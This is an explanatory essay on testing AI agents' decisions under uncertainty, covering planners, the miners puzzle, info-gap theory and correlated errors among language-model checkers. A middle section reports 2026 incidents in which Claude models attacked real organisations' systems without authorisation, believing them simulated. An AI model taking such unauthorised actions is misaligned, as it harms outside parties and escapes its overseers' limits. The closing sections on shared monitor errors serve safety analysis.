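$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -45.$$

More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the correct door is on the left. Going to the junction and turning left is worth $110q - 100$, and turning right there is worth $10 - 110q$. The side path is better than both when $q$ is between about 7.3% and 92.7%.

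If a sign at the junction shows the correct door, going to the junction is worth 10 again. If the doors are equally likely and the sign might be missing, the junction is the better choice only if the agent has at least an 85.5% chance of finding the sign. The agent in the first section that started by reading the access logs was in the favourable situation, because it learned from them what to do next.

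The stability test gives the same result however bad the wrong door is, because a planner that solves each model separately always compares 10 with 2. But if the wrong door were worth 0 instead of −100, the junction would be worth 5 on average, and the agent would be right to go there.

The half-gap theorem from the third section still holds, but it needs a bound on the error in an action's value under the continuation the agent will actually follow. If the agent intends to go left, its estimate of 10 for the junction could be wrong by 110, so a gap of 8 is far too small to certify the choice.

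Repeating the test at each step doesn't necessarily help either. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls a strategy "decisive" if it selects the same action in every world the agent believes possible. The agent's strategy is decisive in the corridor but not at the junction, and by then the agent can no longer avoid both doors. If it could turn back and take the side path, the mistake would only lengthen its route.

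### Planners that expect to see everything after one step

Some planners make this assumption on purpose because it saves computation. A standard example is QMDP, a method for partially observable problems that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It first calculates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$, as if the agent could see the state. It then averages these values using the agent's probabilities $b(s)$:

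$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

For the junction, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 10$. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains, the formula treats the hidden state as perfectly observable from the next step onwards. An action that is best in every state also has the highest average, so QMDP chooses it. Therefore, only actions that QMDP would also choose can pass a stability test that treats each state as a separate, fully known model.

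QMDP's value for a situation is an upper bound on the true value, according to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014). *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a tighter upper bound, the *fast informed bound*, which is calculated as if the agent chooses its next action knowing the previous state but not the current one. At the junction, this bound is still 10, because the correct door never moves and so the previous state reveals as much as the current one.

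The bridge program GIB made the same error in play. Its original method, which *GIB* (2011) describes, dealt the unseen cards at random many times, solved each deal as if all the cards were visible, and chose the play with the best average result. Suppose either opponent is equally likely to hold a missing queen, and the program has four lines of play:

| Line of play | Estimated success | Actual success |
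|---|---|---|
| Assume West has the queen | 50% | 50% |
| Assume East has the queen | 50% | 50% |
| Postpone the guess | 100% | 50% if nothing more comes to light |
| Play so that the queen's location doesn't matter | 100% | 100% |

GIB chose at random between the last two. Both begin with a step that is best in every deal, but only the last is a complete plan that works in every deal.

Even so, the method worked very well. On 180 problems from a commercial bridge trainer, GIB solved 100 and a rival program 33. At the 1998 world championships, it led a field of top human players halfway through a card-play contest and finished twelfth. Most of its errors on the trainer's problems came from failing to combine several chances, as in the last line of the table, and some came from failing to gather information. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, likewise say that QMDP cannot produce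 policies that act to gain information but works surprisingly well in many cases. The assumption does little harm when useful information arrives anyway, so a good record on ordinary problems is weak evidence about problems where it doesn't arrive.

Treating hidden information as visible can also make a planner too cautious. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors. The first player can leave and score −0.6, or play for an average score of 0 against an opponent who cannot see the first player's choice. A program that solves each case separately gives the opponent the winning reply to every choice, so it calculates that playing always scores −1 and leaves.

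### The miners: a good action that is best in neither state

The stability test approves a bad action at the junction, and it can also overlook a good one. In one puzzle, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, took the case from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, dates Parfit's version to 1988.

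| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are. But blocking neither is not the best action in either state, so a search for an action that is optimal in every state can never find it. Choosing from a list of the best actions in each state would also miss it. A University of Washington course also teaches that when a planner is unsure which of several worlds it is in, the best action may not be the best in any one of them.

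Under the stability test, the rescuers would find no action that is best in both states, so they would stop. Stopping saves nine miners here only because the cautious action happens to be doing nothing. If doing nothing drowned everyone and opening a drain saved nine miners in both states, the test would still not select opening the drain.

Kolodny and MacFarlane use the rescue case to argue against the view that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. G. E. Moore defended that view by saying that we can be justified in choosing what is probably best. The rescuers cannot use this defence, because they are certain that blocking neither isn't the best action in light of all the facts. The defence also fails for a driver at a blind country crossroads. Speeding through is best if no car is coming, which is very probable, but the driver should still slow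 down. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. They quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that the choice depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as on how the options rank given all the facts. The stability test also ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are at the junction.

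New information can change which action is cautious without revealing where the miners are. In a variant by Kolodny and MacFarlane, an adviser who knows more about the flow of water sees that leaving both shafts open would seal A and flood B, but blocking A would eventually split the water between the shafts and drown one miner, whichever shaft the miners are in. The rescuers should now block A. So an investigation can be worthwhile even if it cannot settle the original question.

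Philosophers still disagree about the logic of the puzzle. It seems true that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and block B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is not always valid. Willer (2012) replied that the puzzle is not enough to show this, while *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) again rejects the rule. The planning problem doesn't depend on how they resolve this, because the numbers in the table show that the best action in each state can be a poor choice for someone who doesn't know the state.

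### What solving each scenario separately leaves out

Operations researchers have made a similar objection to sensitivity analysis. Wallace argued in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2000) that the stability of a linear program's solution has little to do with whether that solution is optimal when the data are uncertain. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace, 2003) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that makes desks, tables and chairs.

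After lumber and labour costs, a desk earns $17.60 and a table $12.20, while a chair loses $0.60. Demand has a 30% chance of being low (50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs), a 40% chance of being medium (150, 110 and 225) and a 30% chance of being high (250, 250 and 500). If the company knows the demand, its best policy is always to make every desk and table it can sell and no chairs, as sensitivity analysis correctly shows.

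A manager might take this as support for planning around average demand, which is 150 desks and 125 tables, for a predicted profit of 4,165 dollars. But if demand turns out to be low, the company will have spent 9,835 dollars on goods that bring in 3,800. The right plan depends on when the company learns the demand:

| When the company learns the demand | Plan | Expected profit | Profit if demand is low |
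|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying materials | Make what will sell | 4,165 | 1,124 |
| After production | 150 desks, 125 tables | 865 | −6,035 |
| After production | 50 desks, 110 tables | 1,142 | −1,378 |
| After buying, before production | Buy for 80 desks and 110 tables, and if demand is low make 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs | 1,730 | −650 |

If the company has to produce before it learns the demand, the best plan is 50 desks and 110 tables, which isn't optimal in any of the three scenarios. The 51st desk costs 42.40 dollars to make and has a 70% chance of selling for 60, so it brings in only 42 on average. The desk's profit of 17.60 in each scenario assumes that it is certain to sell.

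Chairs become useful if the company can choose what to make after it learns the demand. When demand is low, it turns materials and labour it has already paid for into 200 chairs and sells them for 2,000 dollars. Higle and Wallace describe the chairs as a fallback that lets the company buy more materials in advance. Without chairs, its best expected profit would be 1,160 dollars, so the option to make them is worth 570 dollars. Yet if the company knew the demand in advance, its best plan would never include chairs. A company that solved each scenario separately would see chairs only as a product that loses money, and might close the production line.

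The average-demand plan would fail the strict stability test from the second section, because the best number of desks changes with demand. But the test wouldn't identify the 50-desk plan either, and it wouldn't count the chairs in a plan's favor. A bad plan is more likely to pass if someone describes the action loosely, for instance as "make desks and tables but no chairs", since that description fits the best plan in every scenario.

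### Where separate solutions are good enough

Higle and Wallace accept that sensitivity analysis is appropriate when all the uncertainty will disappear before anyone has to decide. The company would then solve the problem for the actual demand, and the analysis would show in advance how its plan might vary. Sensitivity analysis is also appropriate if the agent can completely revise its first step at no cost once it knows the truth.

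Sensitivity analysis is also sound when the data are only imprecise and one complete plan stays optimal throughout the possible range. According to *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming*, the plan stays optimal as long as errors in the profits are within the maximum tolerance. The sure-thing proof then applies even if the agent never learns the true figures. An unchanged basis is not enough, because the plan may still have to change.

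### Testing whole plans

The fix is to compare complete contingent plans and to include in each model whatever the agent will not know when it acts. A model of the junction then specifies the probability $q$ that the correct door is on the left and what the agent will see when it gets there, instead of stating which door is correct.

Suppose there is no sign and $q$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Going to the junction is worth at most −23, whichever door the agent intends to take, so the side path is the best plan in every model and passes the test. In the miners case, blocking neither shaft is the best plan for every probability from 10% to 90%. If a sign always shows the correct door, the plan "go to the junction and follow the sign" is worth 10 for every $q$ from 0 to 1, and it is the same plan even when it leads the agent to different doors in different worlds.

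The value of a complete plan is linear in $q$, so a plan that is at least as good as every other at both ends of a range is also at least as good everywhere between them. Checking only the extreme models is therefore enough for complete plans. A test of first steps also has to include intermediate probabilities, because a first step that is best at both extremes may not be best between them. With no sign, for example, going to the junction is the best first step at $q = 0$ and at $q = 1$, but not at any value between 7.3% and 92.7%.

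The computation needed to compare all contingent plans grows quickly with plan length. With three actions and two possible observations after each step, there are 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Requiring one plan to be optimal in every model can also stop the agent because of minor differences late in the plan.

A weaker condition is enough to justify the first step. The agent needs one continuation $c^*$ that it can actually follow, such that

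$$V_m(a^*, c^*) \;\ge\; V_m(b, c) \quad \text{for every } b \ne a^*, \text{ every } c \text{ and every } m.$$

Averaging over the models, as in the sure-thing proof, shows that $a^*$ followed by $c^*$ is at least as good as any plan that starts differently, whatever the probabilities. The continuation does not have to be optimal. For example, suppose the sign is right 95% of the time, wherever the correct door is. Going to the junction and following the sign is then worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$. An agent that knew the correct door would ignore the sign and get 10, so following the sign is not optimal in either of the original two models. But in both models, following it is worth more than the side path's 2, so the agent can go to the junction without knowing which door it will take. If the sign were right only 90% of the time, following it would be worth −1, and the condition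 would fail.

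## Which perturbed models must be included, and how far should they reach?

The same decision can pass or fail the stability test depending on which models are in the perturbation set. Suppose the estimated probability $p$ that someone still needs the files is 0.02. Deleting the directory passes if the set includes models with $p$ up to 0.04, but fails if the range extends to 0.10.

If the set contains only the agent's own model, every decision that isn't a tie passes the test. If the set runs from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, no decision passes, because deleting is best at one end and asking is best at the other. If it includes every world that anyone can describe, almost every action fails, even one that looks harmless, because another action is better in at least one of those worlds. For example, asking the owner is a mistake if an attacker reads the owner's messages, and archiving is a mistake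 if the archive server is about to fail. The designer therefore has to leave some models out, and each omission could let a harmful action pass.

For a single number such as $p$, data can help to set the range of values to test. Suppose the agent has records of 200 similar directories, four of which turned out to be in use. A 90% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.7% to 4.5%, and deleting is best throughout it. A 99% interval runs from 0.3% to 6.2%, and archiving is better for values above the 5% threshold. The decision to delete is therefore stable across the 90% interval but not the 99% interval, so someone still has to decide how much confidence the agent needs.

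### The radius of stability and info-gap robustness

Instead of fixing the set in advance, an analyst can calculate how large it could be before the decision changed. The *radius of stability* is the largest distance from an estimate within which some chosen property always holds. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, quotes uses of the term from 1957 onwards, in fields that include numerical analysis and control engineering. Let $U(\alpha)$ be the set of all models within distance $\alpha$ of the agent's own. For the stability test, the radius of an action $a$ is

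$$\rho(a) = \max\{\alpha \ge 0 : V_m(a) \ge V_m(b) \text{ for every } b \in A \text{ and every } m \in U(\alpha)\}.$$

If the estimate is 0.02, the radius for deleting is 0.03, because deleting and archiving tie at 0.05. The maximum tolerance of a linear program is also a radius of stability, with distance measured as a percentage error.

*Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, uses the same construction but requires a good enough result instead of the best one. An info-gap, according to the Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, is the disparity between what people know and what they would need to know for a reliable decision. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value $r$. The robustness of an action is then the largest error at which its worst value is still acceptable:

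$$\hat\alpha(a) = \max\{\alpha \ge 0 : V_m(a) \ge r \text{ for every } m \in U(\alpha)\}.$$

The most robust action in the directory example depends on $r$. The table shows how far $p$ can be from the estimate of 0.02.

| Minimum acceptable value | Delete | Archive | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.025 | 0.005 | never acceptable |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | never acceptable |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | acceptable for every $p$ |

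Deleting is the most robust action if the agent needs a value above 5, but archiving is more robust than deleting if it needs less. A demanding requirement can therefore favour the riskier action. Ben-Haim (2010) uses this kind of reversal to distinguish info-gap from the worst-case rule. If $p$ could be as high as 0.10, the worst-case rule would favour archiving, but an info-gap agent that needed a value of 5.5 would still delete, because deleting reaches that value over a wider range of $p$. Sniedovich objects that the robustness formula is itself a worst-case model. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe info-gap choices in worst-case terms, but denies that the two rules always recommend the same action.

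If the requirement is a safety limit, info-gap robustness measures how far safety invariance extends. Deleting breaks the directory owner's 1% limit at the estimate of 2%, so it has no robustness, although its radius of stability is 0.03. Archiving meets the limit for every $p$.

Both measures depend on how the analyst defines distance. In the glass factory from the second section, the plan of two doors and six windows stays best if both profits are wrong by up to 43%, or if both are wrong by up to 180 dollars. A fall in the window profit from 500 to 300 dollars is within the percentage radius but outside the dollar radius. The reverse is true of a rise in the door profit from 300 to 450 dollars.

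### What a neighbourhood of a poor estimate can show

Ben-Haim recommends info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, when even the best models and data may be badly wrong. Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that the theory is unsuitable for that purpose. If the estimate could be a wild guess, and nobody can say which values are more likely, we have no reason to expect the truth to be near the estimate. An action can succeed for every value close to a bad guess and still fail for almost all the others.

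For example, suppose an agent guesses that programs request files from a directory twice a day, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 1,000. It has two plans:

- *Slow storage* moves the files to a disk that can serve up to 10 requests a day.
- *Scan and delete* first runs a scan that detects any directory with eight or more requests a day and leaves it alone. Otherwise, the agent deletes the files. The owner tolerates this if there were no more than five requests a day.

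Slow storage works for 0 to 10 requests, so it tolerates an error of 8 in the guess of two requests. Scan and delete works for 0 to 5 requests and for 8 to 1,000, so it tolerates an error of only 3. Slow storage is therefore the better plan under info-gap theory. But if the guess is worthless, scan and delete is better, since it fails at only two of the 1,001 possible values.

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis is not local, because its sets usually expand without limit. An analyst using it doesn't assume that the estimate is right, but asks "how wrong can our best guess be" before the result becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich answers that the expansion stops at the first unacceptable value. For scan and delete, the expansion stops at six requests, so the calculation leaves out all the values from eight upwards at which the plan works.

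Ben-Haim's other argument relies on what he calls proxy theorems, which prove that under certain conditions the more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. In the directory example, for instance, if the agent needs a value of 4, deleting is acceptable up to $p = 0.06$ and archiving up to $p = 0.10$. Archiving is acceptable whenever deleting is, so it is at least as likely to be acceptable, however probable the different values of $p$ are. The two plans for handling requests don't have this relationship, because each works at some values where the other fails.

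The ecologist Mark Burgman defended info-gap theory on practical grounds. Conservation biologists had used it to choose nature reserves, and Burgman argued in 2008 that people eventually have to commit to one plan, and then want to know how far reality can depart from their estimate before the plan fails. Sniedovich (2008) pointed out in reply, in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, that the published applications, some of them co-written by Burgman, had made the stronger claim of finding robust decisions under severe uncertainty. A 2013 review of ecological applications by Hayes and colleagues, which Sniedovich quotes in a later addition to the page, raised four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in modelling errors, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility.

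Burgman's question is sensible for an agent about to act, but a safety test also needs evidence about the likely size of the error. A radius of 0.03 means that deleting stays best if the estimate is wrong by up to 3 percentage points, but it is not evidence that the error is that small. The 200 records provide some evidence of that, while a guess by a language model with no record of accuracy provides almost none, even though the calculated radius is the same. Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement that the theory leaves to the decision maker.

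### Changes of structure

The models so far differ only in the value of a *parameter*, a number such as $p$ that appears in all of them. A change of *structure* alters what the model contains, for example by adding a variable, a person or a causal link. Regan and colleagues (2005), who apply info-gap theory to conservation, similarly note that a management action may fail because analysts used the wrong probabilities and values, or because they left out a relevant state of the system. Info-gap theory can handle uncertainty about the shape of a function as well as about a number, but someone still has to specify what is uncertain.

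Suppose the directory also holds backups that a nightly program makes for other teams, and that either deleting or archiving the directory would break the program, at a cost of 1,000. The agent's model does not include the program. Let $r$ now be the probability that the program exists. The correct values are

- $10 - 100p - 1000r$ for deleting,
- $6 - 20p - 1000r$ for archiving,
- $2$ for asking.

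With $p = 0.02$ and $r = 0.01$, asking is worth 2, deleting −2 and archiving −4.4. No value of $p$ in the original model can produce this ranking, because deleting beats archiving only when $p$ is below 0.05, and deleting is then worth more than 5. The agent would therefore never discover the problem by varying $p$ alone. A probability of just over 0.6% that the program exists is enough to make asking the best action.

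A radius is little help with structural changes, because there is no natural distance between a world with a backup program and a world without one. The designer needs a list of specific alternatives. For an agent that uses software tools, the list might include a second user who relies on the same files, an instruction from someone without the authority to give it, and a tool with undocumented effects. If the list omits the true alternative, changing the plausibility threshold cannot add it. In the SafeCommit example, the term for such omissions was the larger of the two.

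### What other decision theories permit when the models disagree

Several older theories also start from a set of probabilities. The stability test stops the agent when those probabilities favour different actions, but the older theories don't always do so.

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people may be unable to rank two options, because they prefer one to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. He also assumed *inertia*, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of *E-admissibility* permits any action that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. *Maximality*, a rule associated with the statistician Peter Walley, permits any action unless a single rival has a higher expected value under every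 probability.

For $p$ between 0 and 0.10, with asking as the status quo, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Condition for acting | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stability test | best under every probability | none, so ask |
| Bewley | better than the status quo under every probability | archive |
| Levi | best under at least one probability | delete or archive |
| Walley | no single rival is better under every probability | delete or archive |

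Bewley's rule allows archiving because archiving is worth at least 4 and asking is worth only 2. The stability test also requires archiving to beat deleting everywhere, which it doesn't when $p$ is small. Bewley's condition is therefore easier to meet for an agent with a safe status quo, and it still excludes deleting.

Levi's and Walley's rules often agree, but they disagree in a variant of the miners case where blocking neither shaft saves only four miners instead of nine. Whatever the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking the shaft more likely to hold them would save at least five on average. Levi's rule therefore excludes blocking neither. Walley's rule permits it because no single alternative is better under every probability. Blocking A saves nobody if the miners are in B, and blocking B saves nobody if they are in A.

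These two rules are a poor basis for letting an agent act without supervision. Levi's rule identifies choices that a reasonable person could defend, but many of those choices are unsafe. For example, it permits deleting the directory on the basis of a single optimistic model, even if the risk is ten times the owner's limit under other plausible models.

### When the status quo does harm

Bewley's rule and the stability test both depend on what happens if the agent doesn't act. Suppose the disk will fill up overnight and stop an important database, so that asking and waiting for an answer is worth −50 instead of 2. If $p$ ranges from 0 to 0.10, the agent still asks under the stability test, although archiving is worth at least 4 in every model.

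The result also depends on what counts as the status quo. If the system has already scheduled the directory for deletion at midnight, deletion is the status quo. Neither archiving nor asking is better than deleting for every $p$, so under Bewley's rule the deletion goes ahead. The same rule, with the same probabilities and values, excluded deletion when asking was the status quo. A designer who relies on inertia for safety therefore has to choose a safe fallback and check that it remains safe for as long as the agent waits.

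Enlarging the perturbation set makes disagreement more common, so the agent falls back more often. This makes the agent safer only to the extent that falling back does less harm than acting.

### Higher stakes, larger sets

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the economist and decision theorist Brian Hill ties the size of the set to what is at stake. He imagines a governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize fields. The experts disagree somewhat about how likely the fumes are to reach the fields, but the governor takes a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 as representative of their opinions and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a company proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The pollen is as likely to reach the other fields as the fumes were, but both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times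 larger. The governor no longer trusts the estimate enough to rely on it.

Neither an ordinary expected-value calculation nor a stability test with a fixed set of perturbed models can justify that hesitation, because multiplying every value by a thousand leaves their order unchanged. In the directory example, deleting would still be best up to $p = 0.05$, and its radius would still be 0.03.

Hill represents confidence with nested sets of probabilities. A small set expresses precise beliefs that the person holds with little confidence, and larger sets express fewer beliefs with more confidence. A function he calls the *cautiousness coefficient* assigns a set to each level of stakes. With the 200 records from earlier, an agent could use the 90% interval when little is at stake and delete the directory. If everything at stake were a thousand times larger, it could use the 99% interval, and the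 decision to delete would fail the test.

Hill also describes a bet on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue, and advisers estimate that at most ten are red. The bet pays 10,000 dollars for a blue ball and loses 1 million dollars for a red one. If the advisers are right, its expected value is at least 9,989.90 dollars. Given only what the governor knows for certain, its expected value could be as low as −100 dollars. Hill argues that it is reasonable to trust the advisers and take this bet, but to refuse a bet with both amounts a thousand times larger.

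In the version Hill studies in detail, the decision maker chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value over the selected set. The version in Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, is closer to the stability test because it uses Bewley's unanimity rule. Under that rule, a person has a definite preference between two options only if all the probabilities in the set for those stakes rank them the same way.

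Stakes-dependent sets have a weakness when applied to agents, which can divide one large decision into many small ones. Hill considers an urn of unknown composition from which someone has drawn fifteen balls, nine of them black. A bet that wins 15 dollars on black and loses 10 on white has a positive expected value if more than 40% of the balls are black. Someone might accept one such bet but be undecided about taking 100,000 of them on the same draw, with a possible loss of 1 million dollars. Yet they might also prefer each additional bet to stopping, until they had accepted all 100,000. Similarly, an agent that deleted 100,000 files one at a time could pass a lenient test for each deletion.

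Whether this happens depends on how the agent measures stakes. If it considers only the difference the next bet could make, the stakes never exceed 15 dollars. If it considers the worst total outcome, the stakes rise with each bet, and so does the confidence it needs. Hill lists both as possible measures without choosing one. For a safety test, the worst total outcome is the better choice.

A person who lacks the required confidence may still have to choose. Hill describes two options, relying only on beliefs held with enough confidence or following hunches. His example of the first is a government that bases its climate policy only on scientific certainties and ignores less established expert opinion. Such a government could do far too little, again leaving a harmful status quo in place. Hill also finds that requiring more confidence at higher stakes adds another obstacle to mutually beneficial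 trades in markets.

### A missing possibility in the 2026 incidents

Four recent incidents show how much can depend on one structural alternative, although nobody applied the stability test to them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how versions of Anthropic's AI system Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The people running the exercises had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

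Suppose someone had tested the decision to attack by varying the target's software, passwords and defences. Attacking might have been the best action in all these models, because in each one the target was a simulation with nobody to harm. The test also needed a model in which the target was real and the attack affected people outside the exercise. If the agent's objective counted harm to those people heavily enough, attacking would not be the best action in that model, and the test would stop it.

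Claude's own sense of what was plausible would have been a poor guide to which perturbed models to include. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed its tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. A test limited to the possibilities Mythos 5 considered plausible at the time might therefore have excluded the possibility that the system was real. A copy without the earlier context would have been more likely to include it.

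Considering the right possibility is not always enough either. In another incident, an internal research version of Claude spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic reran the situation, the model continued the attack in most runs.

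Anthropic also reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it noted that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route. Someone who varied only the signs and watched its actions would have found its behaviour stable, even though it was harmful.

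In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Adding "this is real" to the set would therefore not have helped. The set needed a model in which nobody had authorised the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

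## How much does agreement show when the models share their errors?

Designers can rarely be sure that a perturbation set contains the true world, so agreement among the models usually can't prove that an action is safe. It can still be evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often harmful actions pass the stability test compared with safe ones.

Suppose that 10% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful, and that 90% of the safe ones pass. Out of 1,000 proposals, 810 safe actions then pass. If 5% of the harmful actions also pass, 5 of the 815 actions that passed are harmful, or 0.6%. If 60% of the harmful actions pass, the figure is 60 out of 870, or 6.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

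$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{harm})}{\Pr(\text{safe})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{harm})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

The test affects only the last fraction, which is 1/18 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. If harmful and safe actions pass equally often, as they do when an agent ignores its model, the fraction is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the action is safe.

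This formula does not include the number of models. Agreement is evidence of safety only if at least one model would probably have disagreed had the action been harmful. In the directory example, if the danger came from the nightly backup program, varying $p$ would not produce that disagreement, however many values we tried.

### Five models with a common source of error

Suppose five models each check an action, and each wrongly approves one in ten harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all five approve a harmful action with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 cases.

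Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from one shared source, such as an outdated document that all five learned from. The document misleads all five together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each model errs on its own with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The probability that all five are wrong is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^5 \approx 0.05,$$

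or about once in 20 cases. Each model is as accurate as before, but all five miss a harmful action 5,000 times as often. Adding a second model to the first lowers the rate of joint error from 10% to 5.3%, and no number of further models can bring it below 5%.

Given the base rate and safe pass rate above, the chance of harm after a unanimous pass would be about 1 in 810,000 if the models' errors were independent, but it is 0.6% with the shared source of error.

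For two models, the error rates and the correlation between the errors determine how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

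If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both are wrong on the same case is 0.5% when their errors are independent. It rises to 2.5% at a correlation of 0.3, and to at most 5% when the weaker model repeats every error of the better one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models are wrong at once when there are three or more. Suppose each of three models is wrong in 10% of cases, and each pair is wrong together in 2%. All three could be wrong together in 2% of cases, or never.

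### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly by giving many language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

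Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

High accuracy alone makes models agree, so a fair measure has to correct for it. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement beyond this level, on a scale where independent models score 0 and the maximum is 1. If two models with 90% accuracy answered yes-or-no questions and agreed on 91% of them, their score would be $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)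 = 0.5$. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Similarity also biases a model that checks another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had done better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. A checker that resembles the agent may therefore approve the errors they share.

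Most of these tests use factual questions, but a world model predicts what will happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster will usually surprise the others. But the gap between models and people suggests that asking a second language model to predict an action's consequences adds less than asking a second person.

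High agreement can even hide mediocre accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

A common way to express shared error is to convert a panel of models into an equivalent number of independent ones. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the *effective number of votes* is

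$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to 2.5 effective votes.

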